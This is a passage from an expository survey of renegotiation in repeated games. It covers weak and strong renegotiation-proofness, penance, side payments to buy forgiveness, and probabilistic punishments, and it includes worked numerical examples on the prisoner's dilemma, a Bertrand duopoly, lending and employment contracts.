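Bernheim and Ray keep the weak test for comparisons within an agreement and look for a less demanding test than the strong one for comparing it with other agreements. In Farrell and Maskin's description, one agreement directly dominates another if some continuation of the first is better for both players than some continuation of the second. It dominates the other if a finite chain of direct dominations connects them. A WRP agreement is consistent if it dominates every WRP agreement that dominates it, and Bernheim and Ray prove that a consistent agreement always exists.

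In the Bertrand duopoly, firms that shared the profit equally were tempted to abandon a punishment worth 0.45 and 0.53 for a new division of 0.46 and 0.54. Suppose that under the new division, a punishment of firm 2 would leave each firm with about 0.49. Both firms would then prefer the equal division they had given up. Either firm can therefore refuse the switch by arguing that the new agreement would not last.

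To reason like this, the firms must be able to compare whole agreements, including punishments that nobody has yet had to carry out. Farrell and Maskin doubt that the reasoning would always convince the firms, especially if the rival agreement is consistent too. The firms could then argue for either agreement, and would have no particular reason to stay with the one they have. In Bernheim and Ray's defense, Farrell and Maskin say only that strengthening the weak test is hard, and "we must take what we can." A consistent agreement is guaranteed to exist, which is an advantage over the strong test, but the predictions can be strange. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, only cyclic behavior is consistent at some intermediate discount factors.

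Pearce allows a punishment that both players dislike. He asks whether some other agreement would have spared them any outcome that bad, rather than comparing outcomes within one agreement.

If agreements must treat the two players alike after every history, penance is excluded. Under one such agreement for the prisoner's dilemma at δ = 0.9, both players defect for one period after a defection and then cooperate again. The punishment is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18 to each player. A deviator gets 3 + 0.9 × 18 = 19.2, which is less than the 20 from continued cooperation, so the threat deters him. But the agreement fails the weak test because both players would rather skip the punishment and get 20.

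Under Pearce's criterion, the players can reject a continuation only if it is worse for both than the worst continuation of another agreement. The grim trigger fails because it can leave the players with 0, while the milder agreement never leaves them with less than 18. The milder agreement passes because any agreement of this kind that sustains cooperation without randomizing must threaten at least one period of mutual defection, and the players can expect at most 18 when that period begins.

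Pearce argues that players can't skip a punishment once and still count on it in the future, because whatever justifies an exception today will justify one next time. A player who proposes to forgive is therefore relying on a future punishment that he has just shown to be unbelievable. The players need to be able to see this and refuse to make exceptions. The argument seems strongest where the same temptation will recur, and weaker where both players have good reason to think that a breach was a one-off.

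Farrell and Maskin report Pearce's result that the welfare loss from renegotiation, as he defines it, vanishes as δ approaches 1. According to *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, less patient players may not reach full cooperation because they lack a punishment that is both credible and severe enough. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti later developed the approach for symmetric equilibria, where the worst continuation is easiest to identify because it is the same for every player.

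### A norm that either player can bring back

Peter DeMarzo and Geir Asheim instead assume that the old agreement keeps its force after both players have set it aside, because a social norm supports it and any player can insist on returning to it at any time. In DeMarzo's version, a renegotiation therefore works only if every player involved gains from it now and would still gain after any later history.

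Asheim's version gives a deviator a reason to turn down forgiveness. Suppose the norm prescribes one period of mutual defection after a deviation, then cooperation from then on, whatever happened in that period. Player 1 has deviated, and player 2 agrees to skip the punishment. If both keep the deal, each gets 20. But player 2 can defect anyway and then insist on the norm, which yields 3 now and cooperation worth 18 afterwards, a total of 21. Player 1 then gets −1 + 18 = 17, less than the 18 he would have got by accepting the punishment. If he expects player 2 to defect, he will not ask to skip it.

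In this example, player 2 followed the norm. In Asheim's more general argument, neither player followed it, but under the norm this counts as a simultaneous deviation and is not punished.

Asheim's argument requires that the players remember the original norm in the same way and that each can return to it without the other's consent. Farrell and Maskin assume instead that undoing any agreement, old or new, requires everyone's consent. In their view, the norm's authority came from the players, who have just withdrawn it. The players could equally well agree to punish anyone who cheats on the forgiveness. A defender of Asheim can reply that this promise to punish is part of the new deal, and that what matters is what the players expect to happen after somebody breaks that deal, with a return to the old norm being an obvious possibility. This reply is plausible for a written charter or the custom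 of a large group, but less so for a private understanding between two parties.

If one accepts DeMarzo's concept, renegotiation rules out very little. Farrell and Maskin report that in two-player games without an outcome that both players like best, the concept allows patient players every payoff above the minimum each can guarantee himself. In every game, it allows all the efficient payoffs above that minimum.

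### When the offer to forgive is punished

Safronov and Strulovici challenge the assumption that a player risks nothing by proposing a change. In their model, at the end of each period there is some chance that one player can propose a new continuation, which the other accepts or refuses. They must play any proposal that is accepted, because otherwise they could ignore all proposals and every subgame-perfect equilibrium would survive. If a proposal is refused, the existing agreement can make what happens next depend on who proposed what.

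Take again the agreement in which one defection by player 1 leads to a period of mutual defection. The punishment is worth 18 to each player, and skipping it would be worth 20 to each. Now add a clause that whoever proposes forgiveness must do penance if the other player refuses. The steps are then as follows:

1. Player 1 considers proposing that they skip the punishment.
2. If he does, player 2 can accept and get 20, or refuse and get 21 from player 1's penance. Player 2 refuses.
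3. Player 1 would be left with 17, which is less than the 18 he gets by saying nothing.
4. He makes no proposal, and both players carry out a punishment that both dislike.

The same clause deters player 2 from offering forgiveness, with the roles reversed. A further proposal cannot undo the penance, because the penance is efficient and any change would make one player worse off. *Explicit Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, an earlier version of the work, compares an offer of forgiveness to a bribe. A bribe may benefit both parties, but it fails if the recipient gains more by exposing it.

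A punishment that hurts both sides can survive renegotiation if the game also has an outcome that hurts the proposer and rewards the refuser. How severe the punishment can be depends on how far the players' interests conflict. If one outcome is best for both, neither can gain by refusing a proposal to play it, and very patient players who can propose often enough must end up there. In a game with conflict, player 1 can always propose the efficient outcome that player 2 likes most. Player 2 can't gain by refusing, so player 1 is guaranteed at least his own payoff from that outcome whenever he can make a proposal, and this limits how severely he can be punished.

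Let mᵢ be player i's minimax payoff, and fᵢ his payoff at the efficient outcome that the other player likes most, among outcomes that give both at least their minimax payoffs. Very patient players can sustain any average payoffs with vᵢ greater than fᵢ for both. Conversely, if q measures how often chances to propose arise, an agreement must give each player at least

mᵢ + [q/(2 + q)](fᵢ − mᵢ).

If players have no chances to propose, q is 0 and the minimum payoff is the folk theorem's lower limit. If mᵢ is 0 and fᵢ is 1, the minimum is 0.5 at q = 2 and 0.9 at q = 18. In the prisoner's dilemma and the Bertrand duopoly, however, fᵢ is 0, because the best outcome for one player leaves the other with nothing. A punishment in these games can leave both players with average payoffs barely above 0, almost the same as under the grim trigger. Allowing payments between players widens the scope for conflict,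 which makes it easier to keep everyone in a bad agreement.

A player might still privately ask the other to ignore the conventions. The earlier version answers that this is itself a proposal, which the other player can gain by refusing like any other. That holds within the model but does not explain why two people would come to expect a reward for refusing peace. Miller and Watson, in *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Renegotiation*, also model disagreement explicitly, but Safronov and Strulovici note that play after a failed negotiation there does not depend on who proposed what, which removes the deterrent to making proposals. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024), which concerns players who act through computer programs, likewise assumes that players will not punish a willingness to renegotiate, because treating it as an offence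 seems implausible. Safronov and Strulovici can point to traditions whose members treat a reformer as disrespectful or treasonous. Their mechanism probably describes groups with such traditions better than it describes two firms whose managers can meet informally.

In the newest version, Safronov's *Strategic Renegotiation in Repeated Games* (2025), the players now always agree to return to efficient cooperation when they get a chance to renegotiate. A punishment that hurts both can therefore last only until they next renegotiate. They also renegotiate as often as they can without destroying cooperation, which makes the punishment as short as possible.

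In a Bertrand cartel, the punishment is a price war that costs firm i its share of the profit, sᵢ, for the equivalent of D periods after discounting. The war deters the firm if D × sᵢ is at least gᵢ, its gain from cheating. Each firm therefore needs a share of at least gᵢ/D, which is larger when the war is shorter. In the shortest war that deters every firm, these minimum shares add up to the whole profit. Each firm then gets exactly its minimum, so the firms divide the profit in proportion to their gains from cheating.

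This gives firms a reason to become better at cheating, for instance by lowering their production costs. But in a joint project to which each party must contribute, a party that finds a cheaper way to contribute has less to gain from withholding its contribution and ends up with a smaller payoff.

Safronov acknowledges that one may ask why the players should always return to cooperation when this means forgiving the deviator. He defends the rule because it yields a unique prediction that researchers can test, but a testable prediction is hardly evidence that people follow the rule. The result also covers only two players who do not randomize during punishments, in games where cooperation needs a wasteful punishment. This excludes the prisoner's dilemma, where penance punishes the deviator without waste.

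### Games with a known last period

If the players know when the game will end, they can work backward from the last period, as in Ray's two-period game. At each step, they can reward or punish only with outcomes that have survived so far, and they discard any plan if another is better for both.

Ray applies the procedure to a lender and a borrower. The borrower can put a loan into a good project or a bad one. The lender earns the same interest on both and can dictate the choice. Suppose interest is 10 percent and a defaulter pays a penalty of 110. Suppose also that the borrower earns 65 percent on the good project and 10 percent on the bad one, and that the bad project can absorb at most 120.

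In the last period the lender can safely lend 100, because the borrower then owes 110 and gains nothing by defaulting. With two periods left, the lender can also threaten to impose the bad project in the last period, which would cost the borrower 55. The threat survives renegotiation because the lender loses nothing by carrying it out. He can therefore lend 150, on which the borrower owes 165. But a loan of 150 is too large for the bad project, so the parties would settle on only one outcome with two periods left. With three periods left, the lender therefore has nothing to threaten, and the loan falls back to 100. Over four periods the loans are 150, 100, 150 and 100.

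Cooperation thus breaks down periodically even though nobody has deviated. According to Farrell and Maskin, Jean-Pierre Benoît and Vijay Krishna found that in long games generally, the renegotiation-proof payoffs approach either a single point or a set of efficient payoffs, and that the efficient case is typical.

The procedure removes any doubt about which alternatives the players can trust, but it requires them to agree on exactly when the relationship will end. In the example, one extra period changes the first loan from 150 to 100, and few real lenders and borrowers know so precisely when their last transaction will be. Ray would answer that the swings follow from applying one standard of joint rationality at every date. This answer defends the procedure's logic, but the precise pattern of loans still deserves little confidence.

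### Punishment by many partners

When a player cheats one partner, the player's other partners may join in the punishment. Ali, Miller and Yang (2017), in *Renegotiation-Proof Multilateral Enforcement*, give the example of a firm that fails to pay one of its two workers, after which both quit. Losing both workers is a stronger threat than losing one, but the firm can try to settle separately with each. Earlier work had concluded that such side deals weaken collective punishment. For instance, in a study of medieval merchant guilds, Greif, Milgrom and Weingast considered individual merchants who traded with a city that their guild was boycotting.

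Ali and colleagues study a community in which pairs of members meet at random times and each chooses how much effort to make for the other. Suppose that effort φ costs φ², that each member's net gain is φ when both make that effort, and that all future meetings with one partner are together worth as much as one meeting today. Two people on their own can then sustain an effort of at most 1, because above that the cost saved by shirking, φ², exceeds the future gains, φ. In a community of eleven where everyone sees everything, a shirker risks losing ten partners, so members can sustain an effort of up to 10.

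They could enforce this by ending all cooperation after one offence, which everyone would want to renegotiate. Ali and colleagues show that penance works just as well. The offender makes full effort for the next partner she meets, who does nothing in return, and then everybody cooperates again. In the example she loses 100, which is all that cooperation with ten partners is worth to her, so she is no better off than if the community had shunned her for good. The partner who receives the effort does not want to waive it, and innocent pairs never stop cooperating. On this account, earlier authors found renegotiation harmful partly because they assumed a punishment must treat both sides of a partnership alike.

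When members see only their own meetings, a shirker's next partner does not know that a penance is due. Economists usually rely on contagion, in which anyone who meets a shirker begins to shirk on everybody and cooperation eventually collapses. But two members who both know that something has gone wrong could secretly agree to start again. Ali and colleagues therefore let a member who has seen shirking shirk only once on each partner. Whoever shirked first in the pair then does penance, and the two resume cooperation at the level two people can sustain alone. If both shirked at the same time, neither does penance.

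This milder punishment supports less effort than full contagion, but more than two people could sustain on their own. As the community grows, the proportional loss in effort shrinks to zero, because the number of partners rises faster than each partner's power to punish falls. If one principal deals with many agents who can tell each other how she behaves, as with the firm and its workers, secret renegotiation does not reduce effort.

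Ali and colleagues answer Farrell and Maskin's worry about deals within smaller groups, but only for pairs that meet in secret. When everyone sees everything, their definition considers only changes that benefit all members. Even so, a group that wanted to forgive an offender would still have to persuade the partner who is owed the penance. Ali and Liu (2017) study norms that must withstand deviations by whole groups.

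Safronov and Strulovici extend their model to communities that vote on proposals. If a change needs unanimous consent, the agreement has to reward only one person for voting against the change, and stable agreements always exist. The fewer votes a change needs, the fewer agreements can withstand proposals, and under simple majority rule there may be none.

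## When the deviator can pay for forgiveness

Under the grim trigger, the injured player would forgive without payment. But the deviator stands to lose 18 and should be willing to pay to avoid the punishment. If the players can pay each other, the injured player can charge for forgiveness, and a high enough price can deter deviation even though nobody ever carries out the punishment.

### The price of forgiveness

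The following calculations use only the definitions of g, L and K and do not come from a published model. They treat payoffs as sums of money that both players value equally.

Calling off a punishment saves the deviator L and the punisher K. Suppose the injured party ends up with a share β of the total saving, L + K, and the deviator with the rest. Forgiving for nothing would already give the injured party K, so the deviator has to pay him the difference:

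β(L + K) − K = βL − (1 − β)K.

This payment is the deviator's net loss, before counting his gain, g, from deviating. The more the punishment would hurt the punisher, the less he can charge for forgiveness, because his own desire to stop punishing weakens his bargaining position.

With permanent defection at δ = 0.9, L and K are both 18 and the payment is 36β − 18. If the players have equal bargaining power, β is 0.5 and the payment is zero, so the deviator is forgiven for free. For the payment to offset his gain of 1, β must be at least 19/36, or about 0.53. If β is below 0.5, the injured player pays the deviator to return to cooperation. At β = 0.4, this payment is 3.6.

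The price is the same if the players can reopen talks every period. Each player then loses only 2 when a round of talks fails, but they face the same bargain in the next round.

Whether both players can get a share of 0.53 when injured depends on where bargaining power comes from. If it comes from being the injured party, perhaps because deviators are eager to make amends, the payment can deter both players. If it comes from personal traits, because one player is richer or a better negotiator, a player who gets 0.53 when he is injured leaves the other with 0.47 when the roles are reversed. The stronger player can then deviate and collect a payment of about 1 on top of his gain. In this case, for any punishment that is the same for both players, their net losses add up to L − K. When the punishment hurts deviator and punisher equally, that sum is zero, so the payment can deter at most one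 of them.

To deter both players, L − K must be at least 2g, which favors punishments that cost the punisher little or benefit him. The table shows the deviator's net loss for four punishments at δ = 0.9:

| Punishment | L | K | Net loss at β = 0 | Net loss at β = 0.5 | Net loss at β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 18 | 18 | −18 | 0 | 18 |
| One period of penance | 2.7 | −0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
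| Fine of 2 to a third party | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Fine of 2 to the injured party | 2 | −2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Once the players can pay each other, the penance is no longer efficient, because they earn a total of 2 while it lasts and would earn 4 by cooperating. They will therefore skip it, but with equal bargaining power the deviator still pays 1.8 to do so, which is more than he gained by deviating.

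The effect of a fine depends on who receives it. If the deviator owes money to a third party, both players would rather cancel the payment and share the money. For this reason, the model in Watson's (2021) *Theoretical Foundations of Relational Incentive Contracts* excludes promises to throw money away. If the fine goes to the injured party, the players have nothing to bargain over, because waiving it would cost the injured party exactly what it saves the deviator. Compensation schemes in cartels use the same idea.

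### Making the deviator pay

No court enforces these fines, so they work only if the deviator prefers paying to refusing. In *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, Baliga and Evans (2000) give each player a sum of money every period, which he can keep or hand over but cannot save for later periods. They apply Farrell and Maskin's two tests to this game.

The weak test becomes easy to pass. The punisher holds the deviator to his minimax payoff while the deviator hands over all his money for that period. This gives the punisher more than he could get from any division of the gains from cooperation, so he does not want to stop punishing. Patient players can therefore sustain every efficient division that gives each of them more than his minimax payoff, including the lopsided ones that fail in the duopolies without payments.

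Fines alone cannot sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, although it would be less wasteful if the players could go on cooperating while the deviator paid larger and larger fines. A deviator whose partner keeps cooperating can refuse to pay, defect, and earn 3 every period, so fines can never push him below 3. The same is true of the other player. The agreement would therefore have to give each of them at least 3, but cooperation yields only 4 for the two of them together. So a deviator who refuses to pay must expect something worse than another fine.

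The strong test is harder to pass, and one period of punishment with a fine, followed by a return to the old terms, will not always be enough. The more patient the players are, the less a single period matters to them, so the fine might have to grow without limit. Baliga and Evans solve this by changing the terms permanently. After one period of punishment, the players return to their efficient actions, but the new terms leave the deviator little more than his minimax payoff. With this construction, sufficiently patient players always have an SRP equilibrium, and every SRP equilibrium is close to efficient. The theorem covers two-player games with finitely many actions and, apart from some exceptional cases, rules out the nonexistence that Farrell and Maskin found in the Bertrand duopoly.

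In this model, the agreement fixes the price of forgiveness in advance, and the injured player holds the deviator to it without any bargaining. Baliga and Evans consider whether a deviator might reject such lopsided terms as unfair, and reply that he brought them on himself by breaking an agreement he had freely entered. This reasonably answers the complaint about fairness, but it does not explain why a skilled bargainer would not hold out for a better deal after deviating.

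### Employment without enforceable promises

The same question arises between employers and workers. *Relational Incentive Contracts* (Levin, 2003) studies agreements that the two sides must enforce themselves, such as a promised bonus for effort that no court can measure. It shows that such agreements can be efficient after every history. The parties then respond to a breach by changing how they divide the gains from working together, and they continue the work as before.

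Miller and Watson (2023), in *An Active-Contracting Perspective on Equilibrium Selection in Relational Contracts*, work through a simple case. Effort e costs the worker e² and brings the employer e + e², so it creates a surplus of e. Either side can refuse to work with the other for a period, and then both get 0. At δ = 0.9, a surplus of e in every later period is worth 9e today. If the worker gets all of this when she works and none of it when she shirks, she will exert any effort up to 9, because e² is then at most 9e.

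In Levin's model the employer makes take-it-or-leave-it offers, but Miller and Watson show that the possible equilibrium payoffs would be the same if the worker made the offers or if nobody did. The economist selects the equilibrium in which a good worker gets the whole surplus, and the employer's bargaining power has no effect on it.

### When talks break down

In *A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games With Bargaining*, Miller and Watson (2013) let bargaining power matter. At the start of each period, the players negotiate over how to play from then on and can pay each other. They carry out any credible agreement they reach, and if they reach none, they play that period as their last agreement prescribed for a disagreement. Each player therefore gets what he would have got without a deal, plus a fixed share of what the deal adds.

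The theory's central assumption, "no-fault disagreement", is that play after failed talks does not depend on who proposed what. The name is a little misleading, because play after failed talks can still depend on who deviated in an earlier period, and this dependence is what deters deviation. Without it, the players would bargain from the same starting point whatever had happened and reach the same division, so the deviator would be no worse off. In the employment example, if failed talks always meant a period apart, the worker would exert no effort.

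For the prisoner's dilemma, Miller and Watson have the deviator do penance if talks fail, by cooperating while the injured player defects. Suppose player 1 has deviated, δ is 0.9, and bargaining power is equal. With one period of penance, player 1 would get 17 and player 2 would get 21. Cooperating at once raises the total from 38 to 40, and the players split the increase equally, ending with 18 and 22. Player 1 therefore pays 2 to skip the penance, which is worth 1.8 when discounted to the moment of deviation. If player 2 deviates, he pays the same. This avoids the one-sided result because failed talks no longer hurt both players equally. They always hurt whichever player deviated, so two equally strong bargainers can deter each other even though each expects to forgive.

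Miller and Watson look for the harshest outcome of this kind. The deviator does penance until the players reach a deal, and each period of penance improves his later terms just enough to keep him from defecting. In this game, their method gives the deviator 10 and the injured player 30.

In the employment example, a worker who has performed well may stop working until the employer pays her. With equal bargaining power, this gets her half the surplus, so she will exert effort e only if e² is at most 4.5e. Her maximum effort is therefore 4.5, half as much as in Levin's analysis, and a worker with no bargaining power will exert no effort.

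Unequal power can also help, which is surprising after the one-sided result. Suppose the game from Ray's notes is repeated forever. Both players get 4 from A, 3 from B and 1 from C, and B and C are one-shot equilibria. Player 1 takes 60 percent of whatever a deal adds to the total payoff. If talks fail, the players choose B when player 1 has deviated and C when player 2 has. A deal to choose A instead of B adds 2 a period and leaves player 1 with 4.2 and player 2 with 3.8. A deal to choose A instead of C adds 6 and leaves them with 4.6 and 3.4. Player 1, the stronger bargainer, prefers to negotiate under the threat of C because he gets most of the gain from avoiding it.

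As long as nobody deviates, a coin toss decides which threat applies, and the players average 4.4 and 3.6. A player who deviates gains 1 but loses 0.2 in every later period, a loss worth 1.8 at δ = 0.9. The one-sided result does not apply here because the weaker player pays even when nobody has deviated, so the stronger player has something to lose. With equal bargaining power, both threats would give each player 4, and neither would deter anyone. Miller and Watson's *Supplement to "A Theory of Disagreement in Repeated Games with Bargaining"* (2013) sets out the general construction and proves that the range of rewards and punishments is widest when one player has all the bargaining power.

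The theory improves on strong renegotiation-proofness because its equilibria exist at every discount factor and all give the players the same total payoff. Its weak point is that the result depends on how players behave when they disagree, which nobody observes because players in equilibrium always agree. Miller and Watson point to strikes and lockouts as evidence that parties do hurt each other when talks fail. That is good evidence that disagreement is harmful, but the theory also requires the harm to fall on whoever broke the agreement.

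### Where payment fails

A deviator may not have enough money to pay for forgiveness. Baliga and Evans assume that each player's money in every period exceeds three times the largest gain or loss in the underlying game. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player must therefore have more than 9 a period, although cooperation earns each only 2.

Paying in instalments helps only if the first payment is large enough. Suppose player 1 owes 10, as in the harsh version of the penance. If he paid 1 in every period forever, his prospects would always be as bad as a new deviation could make them, so nothing would stop him from deviating again. To prevent this, he has to pay at least 2 at once, after which he can pay off the rest at about 0.89 a period.

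Each player must also be willing to carry out what follows if talks fail, and the chance to buy forgiveness can undermine this. Suppose cooperating with a defector yields −4 instead of −1. Without payments, penance still works at δ = 0.9, because a deviator gets −4 + 18 = 14 by doing his penance and only 0.9 × 14 = 12.6 by putting it off for a period.

With payments and equal bargaining power, putting off the penance becomes attractive to the deviator, because he can negotiate again in the next period. If those talks failed, the players would get 14 and 21. A deal adds 5, which they split equally, so the deviator gets 16.5. Refusing the penance is then worth 0.9 × 16.5 = 14.85 to him, more than the 14 from doing it, so the injured player's threat to insist on it is not credible. Miller and Watson find that equally strong bargainers can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma only if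 a player who exploits a cooperator gains more than the cooperator loses, both compared with mutual defection. In the original game the gain is 3 and the loss is 1. Here they are 3 and 4, so no amount of patience will sustain cooperation, although it would have survived renegotiation if the players had had no money.

Where courts can enforce part of an agreement, the parties can write a bad fallback into a contract. In *Relational Contracting, Negotiation*, Watson, Miller and Olsen (2020) observe that the last contract sets the starting point for the next negotiation. In *Renegotiation of long-term contracts as part of an implicit agreement*, Kostadinov (2021) studies an employer and a risk-averse worker who sign a contract under which next period's salary varies greatly with output, and who replace it each period before it takes effect. If the worker has shirked, he expects no bonus under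 the old contract, so he has to accept a poor offer. If the employer has broken her word, he expects a bonus whenever the salary turns out low, so she has to offer him more to give up the contract. Even very impatient parties can reach a fully efficient outcome this way, because the contract can make the fallback as bad as necessary. They generally cannot if the employer can shut down the firm, since that limits how much she can lose.

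Finally, the deviator must not be able to get forgiveness without paying for it. If the injured player resumes cooperation in return for a promise of later payment, the deviator will pay only if withholding the money would bring the punishment back. Miller and Watson considered two solutions: an enforceable document, such as a signed bank check, or a rule that the deal takes effect only once the money has changed hands. The second needs no court, but the threat must remain in force until the deviator has paid. If a random draw decides whether there will be a punishment, the price of forgiveness also depends on whether he pays before or after the draw.

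## What renegotiation does to a punishment carried out only with some probability

At δ = 0.9, a deviator loses 18 from permanent defection, although a loss of 1 would cancel his gain. The players can make the threat smaller by making it probabilistic. Suppose they agree that after any deviation they will both watch a random draw that determines whether they defect permanently, with probability p, or go on cooperating. The deviator gains g and expects to lose pL, so the threat deters him if p is at least g/L, which is 1/18 or about 0.056. At that probability, he gets 3 now and a 17/18 chance of future cooperation worth 18, for an expected total of 20, the same as he would get by cooperating throughout.

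In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1980) explains why someone would weaken a threat this way. A threat that works never has to be carried out, so an excessive one does no harm unless it fails. But the threatener may have misjudged the other party or failed to make himself understood, and then he has to carry out a punishment that hurts him too. He should therefore choose the lowest probability that deters. In Schelling's example, the other party gains 1 by defying the threat and ends up with a loss of X if punished, so the probability must exceed 1/(1 + X). This is g/L again, with g = 1 and L = 1 + X, because the punishment turns a gain of 1 into a loss of X.

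If one potential deviator in ten will deviate whatever the threat, a player in the prisoner's dilemma who threatens certain punishment expects to lose 0.1 × 18 = 1.8 from carrying it out. With the lottery he expects to lose only 0.1. Schelling assumes, however, that the threatener is committed to the outcome of the draw. The calculations below are for a prisoner's dilemma in which the players can renegotiate instead. They apply g, L and K directly and do not come from the literature.

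### Forgiveness before and after the draw

The players can forgive at two moments. Before the draw, each expects to lose 1, because pL and pK are both 18/18, so each would save 1 by cancelling it. After a draw that orders punishment, each would save the full 18. (Both figures are valued at the moment of deviation.)

The difference matters if renegotiating lowers payoffs. Suppose the time and trouble of talks lower each player's payoff by 2. Before the draw, neither player would give up 2 to avoid an expected loss of 1, so the draw goes ahead. But if it orders permanent defection, both will renegotiate, giving up 2 to avoid losing 18. The deviator therefore faces a 1/18 chance of losing 2, an expected loss of about 0.11, so he deviates.

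Reducing the loss from talks does not make the players forgive the deviator sooner. If talks lowered payoffs by only 0.5, the players would gain by cancelling the draw, but they would gain more by waiting, since there is a 17/18 chance that they will have nothing to discuss. The deviator's expectations therefore depend on what happens after the draw. To deter him at p = 1/18, talks would have to lower payoffs by 18, as much as the punishment itself.

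The same small loss from renegotiating deters deviation better when punishment is certain. If every deviation led to permanent defection, the players would each give up 2 to end it, and the deviator would lose more than he gained. A short punishment also works. Each player loses 1.8 from one period of mutual defection but would lose 2 by renegotiating, so they would wait for the punishment to end.

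Schelling treats a half chance of a punishment as roughly equivalent to half the punishment, though he notes that a smaller punishment need not reduce both parties' losses in the same proportion. Renegotiation gives another reason to distinguish the two. When a large but unlikely punishment comes due, the players can avoid large losses by forgiving it, but they have little to gain from forgiving a small punishment.

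For the same reason, lowering p does not make the agreement weakly renegotiation-proof. As the players wait for the draw, their prospects are worth about 18.9 each, and this figure approaches 20 as p falls. But after a draw that orders punishment, their prospects are worth 0 at any p, and both would rather return to cooperation. The weak test covers unlikely histories too. One might object that a history with a probability of 1/18 should not disqualify an agreement. But the deviator's entire expected loss comes from that history, so if the players would not go through with the punishment there, nothing deters him. (The random prices in the Bertrand duopoly don't raise this problem, because there the firm punishes for certain and randomizes only how.)

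### When talks may fail

Farrell and Maskin assume that the players always find a deal that both prefer. Suppose instead that they succeed in forgiving with probability r, and that otherwise they carry out whatever the draw decides. The threat then deters if

p(1 − r)L ≥ g.

p must be at least 0.11 when r = 0.5, and at least about 0.56 when r = 0.9. Once r exceeds 17/18, or about 0.94, even a threat to punish with certainty fails. A threat set at exactly 1/18, the lowest probability that works without renegotiation, fails if there is any chance of forgiveness.

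Players who know r can allow for it by raising p. They don't punish more often, since the chance that a deviation leads to punishment, p(1 − r), is still 1/18. The failure of talks is in effect another lottery, and at r = 17/18 the players can set p to 1 and need no draw. But they are unlikely to know r precisely, and small errors matter when it is high. If they set p at 0.56 because they think r is 0.9, and it is really 0.95, the deviator expects to lose only 0.5.

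Permanent defection also gives the players many chances to talk. If they can try to renegotiate at the start of every period, and each attempt succeeds with probability 0.1, the deviator's loss from a draw that orders punishment falls from 18 to about 8.5. The probability p that the draw orders punishment must then be at least about 0.12, twice the original figure. If each attempt succeeds with probability 0.5, the loss is about 1.6 and p must be at least 0.61. Above a success rate of about 0.63 per period, no p is high enough to deter deviation. For failed talks to preserve the threat, they must fail period after period, which seems unlikely when both players want to stop.

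### Penance by lottery

The players can also use the draw to decide whether the deviator does penance. One period of penance lowers the deviator's payoff by 2.7, so p must be at least 1/2.7, or about 0.37. The injured player gains from the penance, so he would lose by giving it up either before or after the draw. Valued at the moment of deviation, cancelling the draw would lower his expected payoff by 0.33, and waiving the penance once it has been drawn would lower his payoff by 0.9. He refuses both, so the agreement is weakly renegotiation-proof.

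A longer penance allows a lower probability. Over ten periods the deviator loses about 17.6, nearly as much as under permanent defection, so p can be as low as 0.057. Ten periods is the longest penance he will accept at δ = 0.9. When it begins, the rest of the game is worth only about 0.46 to him, since he gets −1 in each of the ten periods before cooperation resumes.

This works only if refusing the penance is almost certain to restart it, and in Farrell and Maskin's construction it always does. If a refusal instead led to another draw at p = 0.057, the deviator could defect, get 0 in that period, and then almost certainly return to cooperation. Refusing would be worth about 17 to him, compared with 0.46 for complying, so he would refuse. For him to comply, a refusal must restart the ten periods with a probability of at least 0.997. If the penance lasts only one period, refusing it gains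 him 1 and risks 2.7, so a new draw at 0.37 is enough.

The table below compares the lowest p that deters deviation under each punishment. In the last column, if both players want forgiveness, an attempt to forgive succeeds with probability 0.9.

| Punishment chosen by the draw | Deviator's loss if punished | Lowest p without renegotiation | Lowest p with renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent defection | 18 | 0.056 | 0.56 |
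| One period of mutual defection | 1.8 | 0.56 | None |
| One period of penance | 2.7 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Ten periods of penance | 17.6 | 0.057 | 0.057 |

A lottery over penances requires a draw that both players can see. The injured player would like every draw to order a penance, so if he drew in private, he would always report that one had been ordered. The threat would then be certain instead of probabilistic, though deterrence would be no weaker. If the punishment were permanent defection, both players would be happy to ignore a draw that ordered it.

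Whether forgiveness erodes a probabilistic threat depends on whom the punishment hurts, not on its probability p. If punishing benefits the injured player, he will insist on it both before and after the random draw. If it hurts both players, lowering p reduces what they would save by cancelling the punishment before the draw, but not what they would save by cancelling it after the draw selects it. Deterrence then requires something that prevents free forgiveness, such as a required payment from the deviator.

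### Paying before or after the draw

If the players can pay each other, the injured player can charge for forgiveness before or after the draw that decides whether the punishment is carried out. Before the draw, both players face their losses only with probability p, so the bargaining formula used earlier gives a price p times as large as the price after it. The deviator's expected payment is therefore the same whether he pays the smaller price for certain before the draw or the larger one with probability p afterwards.

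That equality doesn't hold if the deviator can't afford the larger price. Suppose the injured player has all the bargaining power and p is 1/18. Forgiveness then costs 1 before the draw and 18 after it. If the deviator has only 5, he can pay the earlier price but not the later one. But after the draw the injured player will accept 5, because he would lose 18 by refusing. The deviator therefore expects to pay 5/18, or about 0.28, if he waits.

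Knowing this, the deviator won't pay more than 0.28 before the draw either. The injured player might insist that he will forgive only in advance, but once the draw has ordered punishment, he has good reason to change his mind. A deviator with means M can therefore be deterred only if p is at least g/M, which is 0.2 when M is 5, so when punishment is less likely, the payment for forgiveness can deter only a richer deviator.

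In Miller and Watson's theory of disagreement, the players can observe a public draw before they negotiate in each period, so they bargain already knowing what will happen if talks fail. This timing does no harm if the players have ample money. With equal bargaining power, the deviator pays 1.8 to skip one period of penance, so the draw would have to result in penance with a probability of at least 0.56. That is more than the 0.37 needed when the players cannot pay each other, because a deviator who can buy his way out suffers less than he would by doing the penance.

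A lottery can also make a punishment harder to forgive without payment, if the punished party dislikes risk and a court will enforce the result. Maskin (2002), in *On indescribable contingencies and incomplete contracts*, considers a contract that lets one party challenge the other's statements and fines the challenger if the challenge fails. The parties would agree to cancel a fine owed to an outsider, and a fine owed to the challenged party would give her a reason to make even justified challenges fail. Maskin replaces the fine with a lottery in which the challenger is equally likely to pay her a large sum or receive the same sum from her. She doesn't mind risk and gains nothing on average, but the challenger dislikes risk, so the lottery punishes him.

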